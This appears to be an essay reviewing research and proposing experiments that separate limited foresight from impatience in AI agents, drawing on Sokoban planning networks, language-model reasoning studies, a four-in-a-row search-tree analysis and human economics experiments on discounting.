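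Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested the method on risk with more than 4,000 people and found that many mistook the riskless task for a lottery. In one set of tasks, someone choosing correctly would pick the apparently safe option half the time. People who made this mistake picked it 71 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for everyone else. Someone who really dislikes risk and wrongly sees it in the riskless task will behave the same way in both versions, but this doesn't make their choices about real lotteries mistaken.

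The time mirrors are less open to this objection. People who began with mirrors did not know that questions about delays would follow, so they had little reason to read "shrunk 12 times" as a wait. Careless answering is a more serious worry. The blog Data Colada points out about the risk experiments that someone who answers a list of prices at random tends to land near the middle. In the time experiments, the middle is too low for a payment shrunk once and too high for one shrunk 84 times, so inattention alone would produce a hyperbolic curve. Inattention in both versions would also contribute to the correlation between them. The pattern would still reflect error and not impatience, but it might shrink in a simpler format.

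An experimenter working with AI agents can avoid the list by offering one pair of options at a time. It also helps to ask the agent, in a separate session, how much each option pays and when.

### Crossing steps with delay

The following proposed experiment on AI agents varies the amount of reasoning and the length of the delay separately, so that an agent can fail because of either one alone.

The agent chooses between 100 dollars today and a box. The prompt describes six boxes, each of which contains either money or the key to another box. In the one-step version, the box on offer contains the money. In the six-step version, it contains the key to a second box, which contains the key to a third, and so on until the sixth, which contains the money. The boxed money is 130 dollars in half of the trials and 70 dollars in the rest, so an agent can't succeed by always taking the box. The agent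 receives the boxed money either today or in a year.

The score is the fraction of trials in which the agent takes the box when it leads to 130 dollars, minus the fraction in which it takes the box when it leads to 70. An agent that always chooses correctly scores 1, and one that guesses or always takes the 100 dollars scores 0. The table compares a patient agent that can follow only three steps with an agent that can follow any number of steps but has a discount factor of 0.5 per year.

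| | Money today | Money in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Patient agent 1, impatient agent 1 | Patient agent 1, impatient agent 0 |
| Six steps | Patient agent 0, impatient agent 1 | Patient agent 0, impatient agent 0 |

Both agents should succeed when the task has one step and no delay. An agent that fails has misunderstood the question or wants something other than the money, so its other scores are hard to interpret.

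The condition with six steps and no delay corresponds to the atemporal mirror. The patient agent loses track of the keys and can't tell a good box from a bad one. The impatient agent follows the keys to the end and takes the $130, since it doesn't have to wait for it.

A test with one step of reasoning and a year's delay is a stated-outcome test. The patient agent sees the 130 dollars and waits. The impatient agent takes the 100 dollars because, with the delay, it values the 130 at only 65.

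The test with six steps and a year's delay resembles the long tasks in which people notice short-sighted behavior. Both agents fail it, so failure alone doesn't identify the cause. The result becomes useful if an agent passes the other three tests, because two mild faults can add up. Suppose an agent that has followed six keys is only 75 percent sure that the box leads to 130 dollars and not 70, and has a discount factor of 0.85 for a year's delay. It values the box at 115 dollars with six steps and no delay, and at 110.50 dollars with one step and a year's delay, so it takes the box both times. With six steps and a year's delay, it values the box at 97.75 dollars, so it takes the 100 dollars instead.

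The sums need to suit the agent's patience. An agent will choose 100 dollars today over 130 dollars in a year only if its yearly discount factor is below about 0.77. The language models in *EconEvals* were more patient than that, so the delayed sum would have to be closer to 100 dollars to detect their discounting.

### A model that can calculate exactly

People find 50 × 0.96¹² hard, which is why they make so many errors on the mirrors. A model that can run code solves it in one line, so a perfect score on the mirror would show that the agent can use a calculator, but not that it uses one when weighing a delayed payment. The phrase "shrunk 12 times by 4 percent" also suggests a calculation, which "in 12 months" does not. The experimenter should offer the same tools in all four conditions and record whether the agent uses them.

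Following six keys may also be too easy. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and told them which words to look up and add, so the task required no planning and no knowledge recalled from training. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in a single answer. Its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100 steps, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

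Without written reasoning, six steps may instead be too many. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models to combine facts and answer immediately, for example by naming the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of such two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step ones right, and no model did much better than chance on four steps. When the prompt contained all the facts in tables and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two or three steps and got more than 75 percent right on four. Newer models can probably handle more steps. Ward, Gould and Woodruff report in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 has a 50 percent chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. The right number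 of steps therefore depends on the model and on whether it may reason in writing, and the experimenter has to find it in a pilot run.

Varying the number of steps also shows how the agent fails. If it gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it gets six in a row right with probability p⁶. At p = 0.9 that is 53 percent, and at p = 0.99 it is 94 percent. With small slips like these, the score declines gradually as steps are added, whereas an agent with a fixed lookahead depth does well up to that depth and then fails abruptly. Both count as limited foresight, but only the agent with a fixed lookahead has a definite depth to measure.

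### A delay that is only words

A model doesn't live through the year described in the prompt, and it has no use for the money at the end. If it fails only when the money comes in a year, it may be imitating human answers. When Mazyaki and colleagues tested the DeepSeek model, it described its own answers that way.

Enke and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem because their delayed payments were hypothetical. They repeated the questions with 500 people, using real food-delivery vouchers that became valid on a set date. As with the hypothetical money, the hyperbolic pattern was stronger in people who were unsure of their answers. There is no obvious equivalent for a language model. The closest may be a task in which the agent gets the reward only after working through several more turns, so that waiting takes up part of the episode.

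The wording of the delay also needs care. Mráz and Shenk wrote "in 365 days" where they could, because "in a year" brings in associations with the calendar. The conditions in the box experiment could use "in 0 days" and "in 365 days", so that only the number differs. A third version could replace the delay with an irrelevant detail, such as the color of the envelope, to check whether any change to the sentence alters the choice.

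### Steps that make the prompt longer

If each extra step adds a sentence, the six-step prompt is longer, and the length itself can affect the score. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that irrelevant text makes models reason less. Adding a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that models read) could cut the average length of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18 percent, and longer additions could cut it by 50 percent. A drop in score caused by shorter reasoning would look like limited foresight.

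Extra text can also help. In Greenblatt's experiments, adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-step questions from 46 to 60 percent. Small differences in length may neither help nor hurt. *TEMPER* (2026) tested wordier versions of arithmetic and science problems, 15 to 19 percent longer on average, and found almost no loss of accuracy.

Describing all six boxes in every prompt keeps the lengths about equal, but this may not be enough. In *Reasoning Shift*, irrelevant text harmed performance mainly on medium and hard problems, so the same amount of text could hurt the six-step version more than the one-step version. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) examined this interaction over 6,550 questions. Going from a fairly short text to a fairly long one lowered scores by 1.2 points when the question needed little reasoning and by 1.8 points when it needed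 a lot, a difference that could be due to chance. An experimenter could measure the effect directly by adding irrelevant boxes to a six-step version that has no delay and seeing how far the score falls.

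## Does more thinking time make an agent less short-sighted?

The box experiment varies how much reasoning a choice requires. An experimenter can also keep the choice fixed and vary how much the agent reasons by changing its inference-time compute. This is the computation a trained model uses to make a decision, and it increases when the model writes longer reasoning. If the model's weights, the prompt and the payoffs stay the same, extra compute can improve the agent's forecasts but should not change its preferences.

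In the choice between 10 now and 30 after three steps, the patient agent with depth 2 will wait if it can look one step further ahead, while the agent with γ = 0.5 takes the 10 however long it thinks. More thinking time should therefore shift choices toward the later gain if the agent has limited foresight, but not if it has a fixed short-horizon preference.

The effect of extra thinking time should depend on how far away the gain is. Suppose an agent looks two steps ahead without extra time and four steps with it. Extra time changes its choice if the gain arrives at step three or four, but not if it arrives at step two, which the agent could already see, or at step six, which it still can't. Experimenters therefore need to vary the length of the solution as well as the thinking time. Extra time should help most when the solution is long but still within the agent's reach.

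### Patience with noisy forecasts

Forecasts usually get less accurate with distance rather than stopping at a fixed depth. In *Myopia and Discounting*, the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson show that this alone can make a perfectly patient agent look like a hyperbolic discounter.

Suppose a reward with true value u arrives after t steps. The agent can't observe u, so it simulates the future and gets an estimate s, which is right on average but noisy. The variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay and equals n·t. The agent also knows from experience that rewards of this kind have an average value μ and a variance v. If the noise and the rewards both follow normal distributions, the agent's best guess is an average of s and μ in which the less noisy figure counts for more:

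best guess = μ + D(t)·(s − μ), where D(t) = v / (v + n·t) = 1 / (1 + αt) and α = n/v

α measures the noise added at each step relative to the natural variation among rewards. If rewards of this kind average zero, the best guess is D(t)·s. Since s is right on average, the agent on average values the reward at u/(1 + αt). This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, although the agent cares about later rewards as much as immediate ones.

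At α = 1, the agent on average values the 30 at 30/4 = 7.5 and takes the 10. At α = 0.5, it values the 30 at 30/2.5 = 12 and waits. Thinking twice as much could cause this change, because averaging two independent simulations halves the variance of the noise.

Individual choices vary around these averages. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 20, the agent waits in about 39 percent of trials at α = 1 and 58 percent at α = 0.5. An experimenter should therefore look for a change in how often the agent waits, which may take many trials to detect.

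Gabaix and Laibson also prove that a researcher who sees only this agent's choices and attributes them to discounting will estimate its discount function as exactly 1/(1 + αt). An exponential curve wouldn't rule out forecast noise either, because noise that grows exponentially with the delay produces one, though Gabaix and Laibson consider such noise implausible.

Real impatience and noisy forecasts can also occur together. An agent with γ = 0.8 and α = 1 values the 30 at about 3.8 on average, so it takes the 10. As more thinking brings α toward zero, this value rises toward 0.8³ × 30 = 15.36, and the agent starts to wait. With γ = 0.5, the value rises only toward 3.75, so the agent keeps taking the 10. The level at which more thinking stops having an effect is therefore an estimate of the agent's preference, provided the extra thinking has removed the noise.

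More thinking can make an agent less inclined to wait. An agent used to delayed rewards of about 40 would value the delayed reward of 30 at 37.5 when α = 1 and at 36 when α = 0.5, so its estimate falls as it gets closer to the true value. Experiments should therefore include trials in which waiting is the worse choice. An agent whose foresight has improved will wait more often when waiting is better and less often when it is worse, while one that has only become readier to answer "wait" will wait more often in both cases.

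The theory also predicts that agents should look more patient in familiar kinds of tasks, where they forecast better, and when they have more time to think. Both predictions could help to separate the causes. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys behaved as if rewards lost 10 percent of their value per second in an abstract choice on a screen, but discounted very little in a foraging task with similar timing. They also cite an experiment in which people divided work between now and later, and those who had an hour to think first chose more patiently.

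The other prediction is that a hyperbolic discounter who expects to give in to temptation may pay to remove it. A patient agent with noisy forecasts may also change its mind as a reward gets closer, but only because it can see the options better by then, so it has no reason to pay to restrict its later choices. An experimenter could test this by letting an AI agent lock in the later reward for a small fee. If the agent paid, forecast noise alone could not explain its behavior. If it declined, the result would be less informative, because a hyperbolic discounter who doesn't expect to give in would also decline, as would an exponential discounter, whose preferences don't reverse.

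### Extra steps in Sokoban

Experiments with the puzzle game Sokoban cleanly demonstrate a foresight limit in an AI agent. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a small network to play it. The network earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for completing the level, and it lost 0.1 points per step. A push that earned a point immediately could block the other boxes and make the 10 points impossible to earn.

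The network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one step to the next. In a thinking step, the researchers showed it the same picture of the board again and did not carry out the move it chose. This gave the network another round of computation to update its internal state without changing the board.

Six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7 percent. (A later paper by some of the same researchers gives this figure for showing the first picture ten times.) The benefit was greater on levels with longer solutions. Without the thinking steps, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on the levels it solved only with them. An agent that has found the first point but not yet the blocked path would make this mistake.

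This demonstration avoids most of the problems of experiments on language models. The network has no prompt to interpret, no persona to adopt and no human answers to imitate, and the thinking steps don't change its weights or the rewards for solving the level. If it had foreseen the blocked level but discounted it heavily, it would have pushed the box early with or without the extra time.

Researchers can also check what the extra computation does. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers to read a similar network's planned moves from its activations. Over five thinking steps, the network's state was updated 15 times, and the plans became better predictors of its later moves. They then edited the activations to represent a longer route than the network would normally take. In one set of levels,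 the network followed that route up to 99 percent of the time, compared with about 28 percent after random edits to the same layer. During training, the network also began to benefit from thinking steps as these readable plans emerged. These results suggest that the extra computation went into lookahead.

At the start of some levels, the network gains time to think by walking in a circle without touching a box, though it loses 0.1 points per step. Giving it six thinking steps eliminated about 75 percent of these early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced circles with the same number of thinking steps, the network then took the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. Circling loses points immediately and helps only later, so a strong preference for early rewards can't easily explain it.

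In the same network, planning can also produce behavior that looks like impatience. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes, as an agent would if it discounted later rewards or tried to avoid a penalty for each step. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the activations representing a route do not get weaker as the route gets longer. The network builds its plans a few squares at a time, starting from both the boxes and the targets. The shorter route usually connects first and then suppresses the longer one. The researchers used this knowledge to make the network take the longer route.

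Extra thinking time helped only up to a point. Beyond 16 thinking steps, the success rate fell slightly, perhaps because the network had never seen the same picture so many times in training. In the 2024 study, researchers adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag paths. It solved every board up to 15 by 15 squares but failed from 16 by 16 upward, however many thinking steps it had. In the 2025 study, researchers made the connections that extend plans 40 percent stronger, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level. The original network couldn't maintain a long enough path until its weights were changed. An experimenter who had varied only the thinking time might have mistaken this failure for a short-horizon preference.

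### Language models with thinking switched on

The evidence on language models is less clear. *Sparks of Rationality* compared several models with thinking on and off. Thinking made their choices between a gamble and a certain sum follow expected value much more closely, but it did not consistently improve their choices between earlier and later payments. With thinking on, the small model Qwen3-4B required less compensation for a longer delay, the opposite of discounting. The larger Qwen3-8B required more compensation for a longer delay in both modes, though thinking changed the amount.

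These questions gave the size and date of every payment, so longer lookahead can't explain the change in Qwen3-8B. Rios-Sialer and colleagues write that such choices isolate preference from effort, attention and planning. The choices do remove the need to plan, but Qwen3-8B's answers still depended on whether it reasoned first.

More reasoning can make a model look less patient, without changing its foresight or its concern for the future, if the model thinks of a relevant consideration but misjudges its size. *Sparks of Rationality* gives an example in which a model had to choose between 100 dollars today and 105 dollars tomorrow. The model considered investing the 100 dollars, noted repeatedly that the question gave no interest rate, and answered that it was indifferent, even though almost no investment earns 5 percent in a day.

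In a more recent experiment, *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 supervise simulated laboratory samples. After seeing one or more measurements, the model could accept the sample, reject it or continue working on it. In all 1,200 test decisions, too little time remained for more work. The prompt did not say so, so the model had to infer it from the length of each procedure and the final cutoff.

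The researchers measured regret, which is the expected value a decision loses compared with the best available one. On their scale, accepting a sample that is certain to be good is worth about 1 and rejecting it about 0. Average regret was 0.268 without thinking and 0.057 with it. About 70 percent of the improvement came from cases where accepting was best but the model had chosen to continue.

In those cases the immediate option was right, and thinking moved the model toward it. A general increase in patience would have had the opposite effect, so the result is consistent with the idea that thinking improves forecasts. But the model only had to look a short way ahead to see that no further work would fit. The experiment doesn't show whether thinking would help it find a reward many steps away.

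The researchers detected no further improvement when they raised the effort setting to medium or high. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, they detected no benefit from thinking at all, with regret at 0.062 in the fast mode and 0.047 with thinking. Sonnet's fast mode was already about as good as Haiku's thinking mode, so Sonnet may have had little left to gain. Extra time will not change the choice of a model that already foresees everything relevant, so a lack of response to it does not show whether the model is impatient.

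### When extra compute changes nothing

If an agent still takes the smaller gain at a higher effort setting, researchers should first check whether it did any more thinking. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) varied the effort setting for Claude Opus 5 on questions that required a choice between two options. The model produced visible reasoning in none of 720 answers at low effort, none at medium and 24 at high. Its choices hardly changed, but it did very little extra reasoning that could have changed them.

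Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably reduce compute. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), which covers eight models and four benchmarks, agents without reasoning compensated by taking more steps, and at each step they reprocessed a growing record of their work. The study also found that higher effort often raised a model's overall success rate, but the model could fail tasks it had solved at lower effort. An experimenter should therefore count all the tokens an agent uses and compare its choices task by task, because an unchanged average can hide gains and losses that cancel out.

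An agent that reasons more may still not look further ahead. In the fact-network experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent that chose the best-looking next move fell into a trap on its first move in 55.6 percent of cases, compared with 23.6 percent for an agent that simulated some way ahead. An agent using beam search, which keeps several promising partial paths instead of one, used more compute and had somewhat higher final accuracy than the agent that chose the best-looking move, but it fell into a trap on its first move even more often, in 71.9 percent of cases.

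For example, in the choice between 10 and 30, suppose the agent keeps only the three best partial paths and has three ways to take the 10 immediately. The path to the 30 yields nothing at first, so the agent drops it before the search reaches the 30. Keeping four paths would solve this case, but not if there were a fourth way to take the 10. Wang and colleagues prove that for any number of paths kept, there is some task in which beam search discards the best path at the first step.

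They also gave the agents larger token budgets. The agent that chose the best-looking next move gained almost nothing. Their own method, FLARE, kept improving because it simulates the results of different moves and uses them to revise its estimate of the first move's value. If a model reasons like the first agent, a longer chain of reasoning adds more steps judged in the same short-sighted way.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning and planning are distinct, but one of their results suggests that training can narrow the gap between them. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, ordinary prompting succeeded 61.3 percent of the time and FLARE 77.8 percent. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4 percent without FLARE's explicit search. Written reasoning can include lookahead, and whether it does probably depends on how developers trained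 the model. If an agent makes the same choice after more thinking time, that is therefore evidence of a preference only if the extra reasoning considered the later gain. An experimenter can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

### When extra compute changes something else

A shift toward the later gain doesn't prove limited foresight either. A model that reasons for longer has more chance to consider what a prudent adviser would recommend or what the experimenter hopes to see. Either thought could lead it to choose the later gain, even if it had foreseen the consequences from the start.

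Reasoning can also amplify the effect of a persona. In *Sparks of Rationality*, prompts that assigned an emotion shifted the decisions of thinking models more reliably in the direction seen in people, while for many tasks their effect on models without thinking was largely cosmetic. When Mazyaki and colleagues instructed models to be future-oriented or present-oriented, the two that followed the instruction best were also reasoning models. A slight hint that patience is good might therefore have little effect at low effort and a large one at high effort, and keeping the prompt fixed wouldn't prevent this.

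The written reasoning won't always reveal what changed. In another example from *Sparks of Rationality*, a model had to say whether it preferred 20 dollars or 30, with no delay involved. It reasoned that it had no preferences and should answer "indifferent", but then chose the 30 dollars.

Thinking may also just reduce careless errors. Suppose an agent prefers to wait but picks at random between waiting and not waiting in 40 percent of trials. It then waits in 80 percent of trials. If thinking cuts the random choices to 10 percent, it waits in 95 percent. The agent looks more patient, although neither its foresight nor its concern for the future has changed.

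In tasks that run in real time, thinking also affects the payoffs. Barazandeh and colleagues set a deadline for some of their laboratory decisions, after which the system automatically rejected the sample. Haiku's most valuable answers came with more than 400 tokens of thinking, but none arrived within 2.1 seconds. An agent that answers quickly under a deadline might be acting sensibly, since a better answer would come too late. To keep the payoffs fixed, the experimenter has to stop the clock while the agent thinks.

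### Controls for a thinking-time experiment

An experimenter could separate several of these explanations by running the box experiment twice, giving the agent little thinking time in one run and much more in the other. The table shows how each possible effect of thinking would change the score, which is 1 for perfect choices and 0 for guessing.

| | Agent looks further ahead | Agent becomes more patient | Agent makes fewer random choices |
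|---|---|---|---|
| One step, money today | No change | No change | Rises |
| Six steps, money today | Rises | No change | Rises |
| One step, money in a year | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Six steps, money in a year | Rises | Rises | Rises |

The first column covers the case where the agent is patient and can follow three keys without extra thinking and six with it. The second covers the case where the agent can follow all the keys from the start but gives the delayed money too little weight. The third covers the case where the agent has good foresight and enough patience but sometimes picks at random.

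The version with one step and money today has no delayed consequence, so it serves as a control for errors unrelated to the future. If thinking raises the score there, the agent was making such errors, and the experimenter should expect similar improvements in the other versions. If the score is already 1, this control can't reveal these errors, although they may still appear in the harder versions. The version with one step and money in a year is used to detect changes in values or persona. It has no chain of keys to follow, so longer lookahead can't raise the score.

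Another control is irrelevant reasoning of equal length. The agent first writes, say, 500 tokens on how to repot a plant and then makes its choice. If 500 tokens about the boxes help much more, the content of the reasoning matters, not just its length. The experimenter also needs a condition with no reasoning, because irrelevant text can raise a model's score. It did so in Greenblatt's experiments, perhaps by giving the model room for calculations it doesn't write down.

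The experimenter could also control what the agent reasons about. In one group of runs, the agent would trace where each key leads, without comparing the options. In the other, it would use the same number of tokens to discuss how much a year's wait matters, without tracing any keys. If only the tracing improves the six-step choices, limited foresight is the more likely cause. These instructions change the prompt, and an instruction to discuss waiting may suggest that the experimenter wants a patient answer. The experimenter could therefore ask for reasons to wait in half of the discussion runs and for reasons to take the money now in the other half.

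An experiment may need more than two levels of thinking. In Sokoban, comparing no thinking steps with a very large number could have understated the benefit of six, and Haiku's improvement came entirely from turning thinking on. With four or five levels, and paths of two, four, six and eight keys, an experimenter could see whether extra thinking helps first on the shorter paths and then on the longer ones, as it should if the agent is looking further ahead.

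## What happens when the agent is given the consequences, or has already worked them out?

An agent given extra thinking time must still find the later gain by itself, and may spend the time on something else. The experimenter can instead work out the consequences of each action and show them to the agent before it chooses. This gives the agent the same information as a stated-outcome test, but within the original task, with the same rules, tools and history. For example, the experimenter can check whether a coding agent still skips a test when it knows that skipping it will lead to an hour of repairs later.

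### Four versions of the same choice

The proposed experiment has four versions. In the no-help version, the agent sees only the task. In the next-states version, it also sees the situation that each action would lead to after one step. In the final-results version, it sees a table of the size and date of every reward that would follow from each action, through to the end of the task. In the irrelevant-table version, it sees a table of the same length with unrelated information, such as museum opening hours.

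Giving the agent the next states saves it one step of simulation. In the choice between 10 now and 30 after three steps, an agent with a lookahead depth of 2 can then find the 30, because it starts simulating after the first step of waiting and can reach the third. An agent with a depth of 1 still can't reach the third step, but it can read the 30 if it is given the final results.

| | Patient, depth 1 | Patient, depth 2 | Full lookahead, γ = 0.5 |
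|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Takes 10 | Takes 10 | Takes 10 |
| Next states | Takes 10 | Waits | Takes 10 |
| Final results | Waits | Waits | Takes 10 |
| Irrelevant table | Takes 10 | Takes 10 | Takes 10 |

If the agent chooses better when given the final results but not when given the irrelevant table, limited foresight is the likely cause. If the final results don't improve its choices, the experimenter needs to check whether the agent understood them, by asking which action brings the larger total, how large that total is and when it arrives. Asking before the choice would draw attention to the later reward, so it is better to ask afterwards, or to ask a separate copy of the model with the same prompt. An agent that answers correctly and still takes the 10 either gives the 30 too little weight or fails to use what it knows.

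The results of an action depend on what the agent does afterward. Suppose waiting leads to the 30 only if the agent handles the next two steps correctly, which it does 30 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth 9 on average, so the agent is right to take the 10. A table that assumes perfect play would list 30 for waiting, which would make taking the 10 look impatient. The experimenter can avoid this by carrying out the later steps automatically, or by running copies of the agent from each next state to the end and reporting their average result.

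### Parts of the design that researchers have run

*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that showed web agents the pages their actions would lead to. It used 100 user instructions from WebArena, a collection of simulated websites. Four models first saw a page and the correct action, and had to choose which of two pages would come next. They were right 54.75 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models then had to pick the correct action out of ten. GPT-4o was right 53 percent of the time without help and 73 percent when it saw the page each action would produce.

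The user's goal was the same in both conditions, so the improvement suggests that GPT-4o often failed to foresee even one step ahead. However, the experiment had no control with irrelevant text of equal length, and these models are now old.

Giving an agent a simulator is different from showing it the results of its actions. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting. The tests covered four kinds of games and robot tasks. Average success rose slightly for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, stayed the same for one small model and fell for the other six. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in more than 99 percent of its tasks, but its success rate fell from 35 to 27 percent. Making simulation compulsory lowered performance further.

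Qian and colleagues found that models often kept simulating and planning without making progress. The agent had to decide which actions to simulate, interpret each result and remember it while trying the next. An agent that fails at this may still be willing to wait, so an experimenter studying preferences should show the agent the results of all the actions at once.

*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best example of the controls, in an experiment that supplied facts about the present. It paired a planner, which sets sub-goals, with an actor, which carries them out and should hand control back to the planner when a sub-goal is impossible. GPT-5.6-sol did so in 0.4 percent of cases without help and in 94.5 percent when it received the relevant facts about the situation. The figure was 0.4 percent with irrelevant text of the same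 length and 0.1 percent with random facts in the same format, so neither extra length nor the format can explain an effect of that size.

This result also shows a problem with the four-version design. An agent may choose badly because it misread the current situation, and a table of final results could help it by correcting that mistake. To prevent this, the experimenter should describe the current situation accurately in all four versions.

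### Noisy Foresight

Economists have used a very similar design with people. In *Noisy Foresight*, Chakraborty and Kendall (2022) paired a two-period decision with a simpler one in which the second period was already worked out.

In one of their problems, a person divides a dollar between a safe option, which pays 1.50 per dollar, and a project, which returns 2.20 or 0 per dollar with equal probability. After learning the project's return, the person can keep it or swap it for a fixed return of 1. Anyone who draws the 0 should swap it, so the project effectively pays 2.20 or 1, an average of 1.60. In the simpler decision, the person chooses between the safe option and a lottery that pays 2.20 or 1.

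Nobody should keep the low return of 0, so its size doesn't matter. Chakraborty and Kendall replaced the 0 with 0.30, 0.70 or 1 and changed nothing else. Someone who foresees the swap values the project at 1.60 every time, but someone who forgets about it values the project at 1.10 when the low return is 0 and at 1.60 when it is 1, and so invests less when it is 0.

About 60 percent of people invested less, on average, when the irrelevant return was lower. They seldom made the wrong choice once they reached the second period, though the researchers had removed the roughly 15 percent who repeatedly chose the smaller payment there. Even after making the right second choice in many problems, people didn't allow for it when they made the first choice in the next problem.

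Inattention doesn't explain the result. One lottery could never pay less than the safe option, so everyone should have put the whole dollar into it. Only 44 percent did, but close to 90 percent of these more careful people reacted to the irrelevant return.

The comparison isolates the ability to foresee one's own later choice. People received all the money at the same time, so impatience can't explain why they invested less, and there were no other players whose behavior they could misjudge. A dislike of risk would affect a two-period decision and its matching lottery equally. But the lottery is a slightly imperfect benchmark, because people invested more in the two-period version with a low return of 1 than in the lottery, although both offered the same prospects. Chakraborty and Kendall therefore relied mainly on comparisons between two-period decisions, which differ in one number and otherwise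 share the same wording.

People invested more when the safe return was lower, so they took some account of what came after the first period. In the model that best fit their choices, people expect to make mistakes later, especially when the later options are close in value. Adding a discount on second-period payoffs improved the models' fit in 80 percent of cases. Nobody had to wait for the money, so this discount can't measure impatience. Chakraborty and Kendall attribute it to the difficulty of imagining future payoffs.

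An experimenter could give an AI agent the same problems and vary only the return it should never keep. If the agent's first choice changed with that return, the agent would have failed to foresee its own second choice.

### Search that does not reach the decision

An agent can also work out the consequences and then not use them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, looked for this in four-in-a-row, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board and the first to line up four wins. The game is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to play it from memory.

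The researchers held a tournament among 27 models. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covered the 14 models whose complete reasoning was available. These models produced 9,696 reasoning traces, one for each turn.

GPT-5 converted the moves discussed in each trace into a search tree. The first level contains the model's own candidate moves, the second contains the opponent's replies, and so on. The researchers compared a sample of the trees with ones people had drawn by hand, and the two matched closely.

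Models with larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium effort. The weights were the same, so the additional reasoning caused the improvement.

The models gained mostly by considering more moves rather than by looking further ahead. Their average search depth ranged from 1 to about 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves, whereas earlier research put people at 4 to 6 in the same game. Researchers inferred the human figure from people's choices, so the two are only roughly comparable. Among models that considered the same number of first moves, those that searched deeper did not win more. An agent that plays better with more thinking time may therefore be comparing more options at the same depth. By contrast, extra thinking steps improved the plans that the Sokoban network went on to follow.

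### A discount near zero

Chen and colleagues then asked which parts of the tree determined the move. They used a quick score h for any position, based on how close the pieces are to the center and how many incomplete lines each player has. They combined it with the deeper search as follows:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·(value of the best continuation from s)

Here s is a position, and the best continuation is the one that is best for whichever player moves next. The value of a move comes entirely from the ends of the lines the model explored when γ = 1, and entirely from the quick score of the position right after the move when γ = 0.

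Suppose move A leads to a position with a quick score of 0.6, but the model's own search finds a reply that reduces it to 0.1. Move B scores 0.5 both immediately and after the best reply. A player that uses its search chooses B, and one that ignores it chooses A. In the formula, the choice switches from A to B at γ = 0.2.

The fitted γ was near zero for every model. A version that ignored everything beyond the first move predicted the models' choices better than one that used the whole search tree. On turns where only one version predicted the choice correctly, it was the first-move version 1,236 times and the whole-tree version 512 times. Earlier research had found the opposite in people.

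This γ measures how much a model relies on its deeper search compared with its first impression of a position, the quick score. It isn't a discount factor, so it isn't evidence that the models don't care about winning later. The quick score is itself about the future, because three pieces in a row matter only as a step toward a later win. A player who gave no weight to later wins would take an immediate win if there was one, but would otherwise have no reason to prefer one move over another, even to block the opponent. The models' moves, however, followed the patterns in the quick score, and the models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

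Chen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why the model ignores deep search, none of which involves indifference to the final result. The model may be unable to carry a result from the end of a long line of play back to the first move. It may have learned to judge immediate threats instead. Or it may give less weight to distant forecasts because they are less reliable, which could be a sensible policy.

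### Removing parts of the reasoning

A good statistical fit doesn't prove that the deeper search had no effect, so Chen and colleagues edited the reasoning of three models. They deleted some paragraphs, had each model choose its move again using the remaining text, and counted how often the move changed.

When the researchers deleted only the concluding paragraphs, in which the model confirms its decision, the move changed in 0 to 2.1 percent of turns. In the rest of the experiment, they also deleted some of the paragraphs about a particular candidate move. The table shows how often this changed the move.

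| Also deleted | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Everything about the rejected move with the most analysis | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Analysis of the chosen move beyond its immediate effects | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

The reasoning clearly mattered, since deleting everything about the chosen move often changed the decision. But most of the effect came from paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences. When the researchers also restored the deeper paragraphs, the rates of changed decisions fell only to 3.7, 2.1 and 2.4 percent.

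A shallow paragraph may still contain a conclusion the model reached by searching deeper, such as "this move is safe". The deletions would then understate the effect of deep search. The result also comes from a single game.

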